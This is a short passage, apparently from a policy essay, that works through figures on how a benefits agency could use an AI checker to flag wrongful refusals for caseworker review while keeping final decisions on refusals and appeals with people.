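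The agency could still use AI to choose which refusals a person reviews. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 refusals are wrong. If 11.5% of the people wrongly refused appeal and all of them win, the agency corrects 11 or 12 mistakes. If an AI checker flagged 70 of the wrong refusals and 90 of the right ones, caseworkers would review 160 files and could correct up to 70 mistakes. Most flags would be false alarms, but a false alarm would take up only a caseworker's time.

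The checker could miss Ms R., since her file contains no record of her leave. The agency could use the checker to send a letter to every applicant with an unexplained gap, asking what they were doing in those months. The agency should not let the checker confirm a refusal or close an appeal, because then an applicant whose reply it rejected would never reach the person who could approve her payment.
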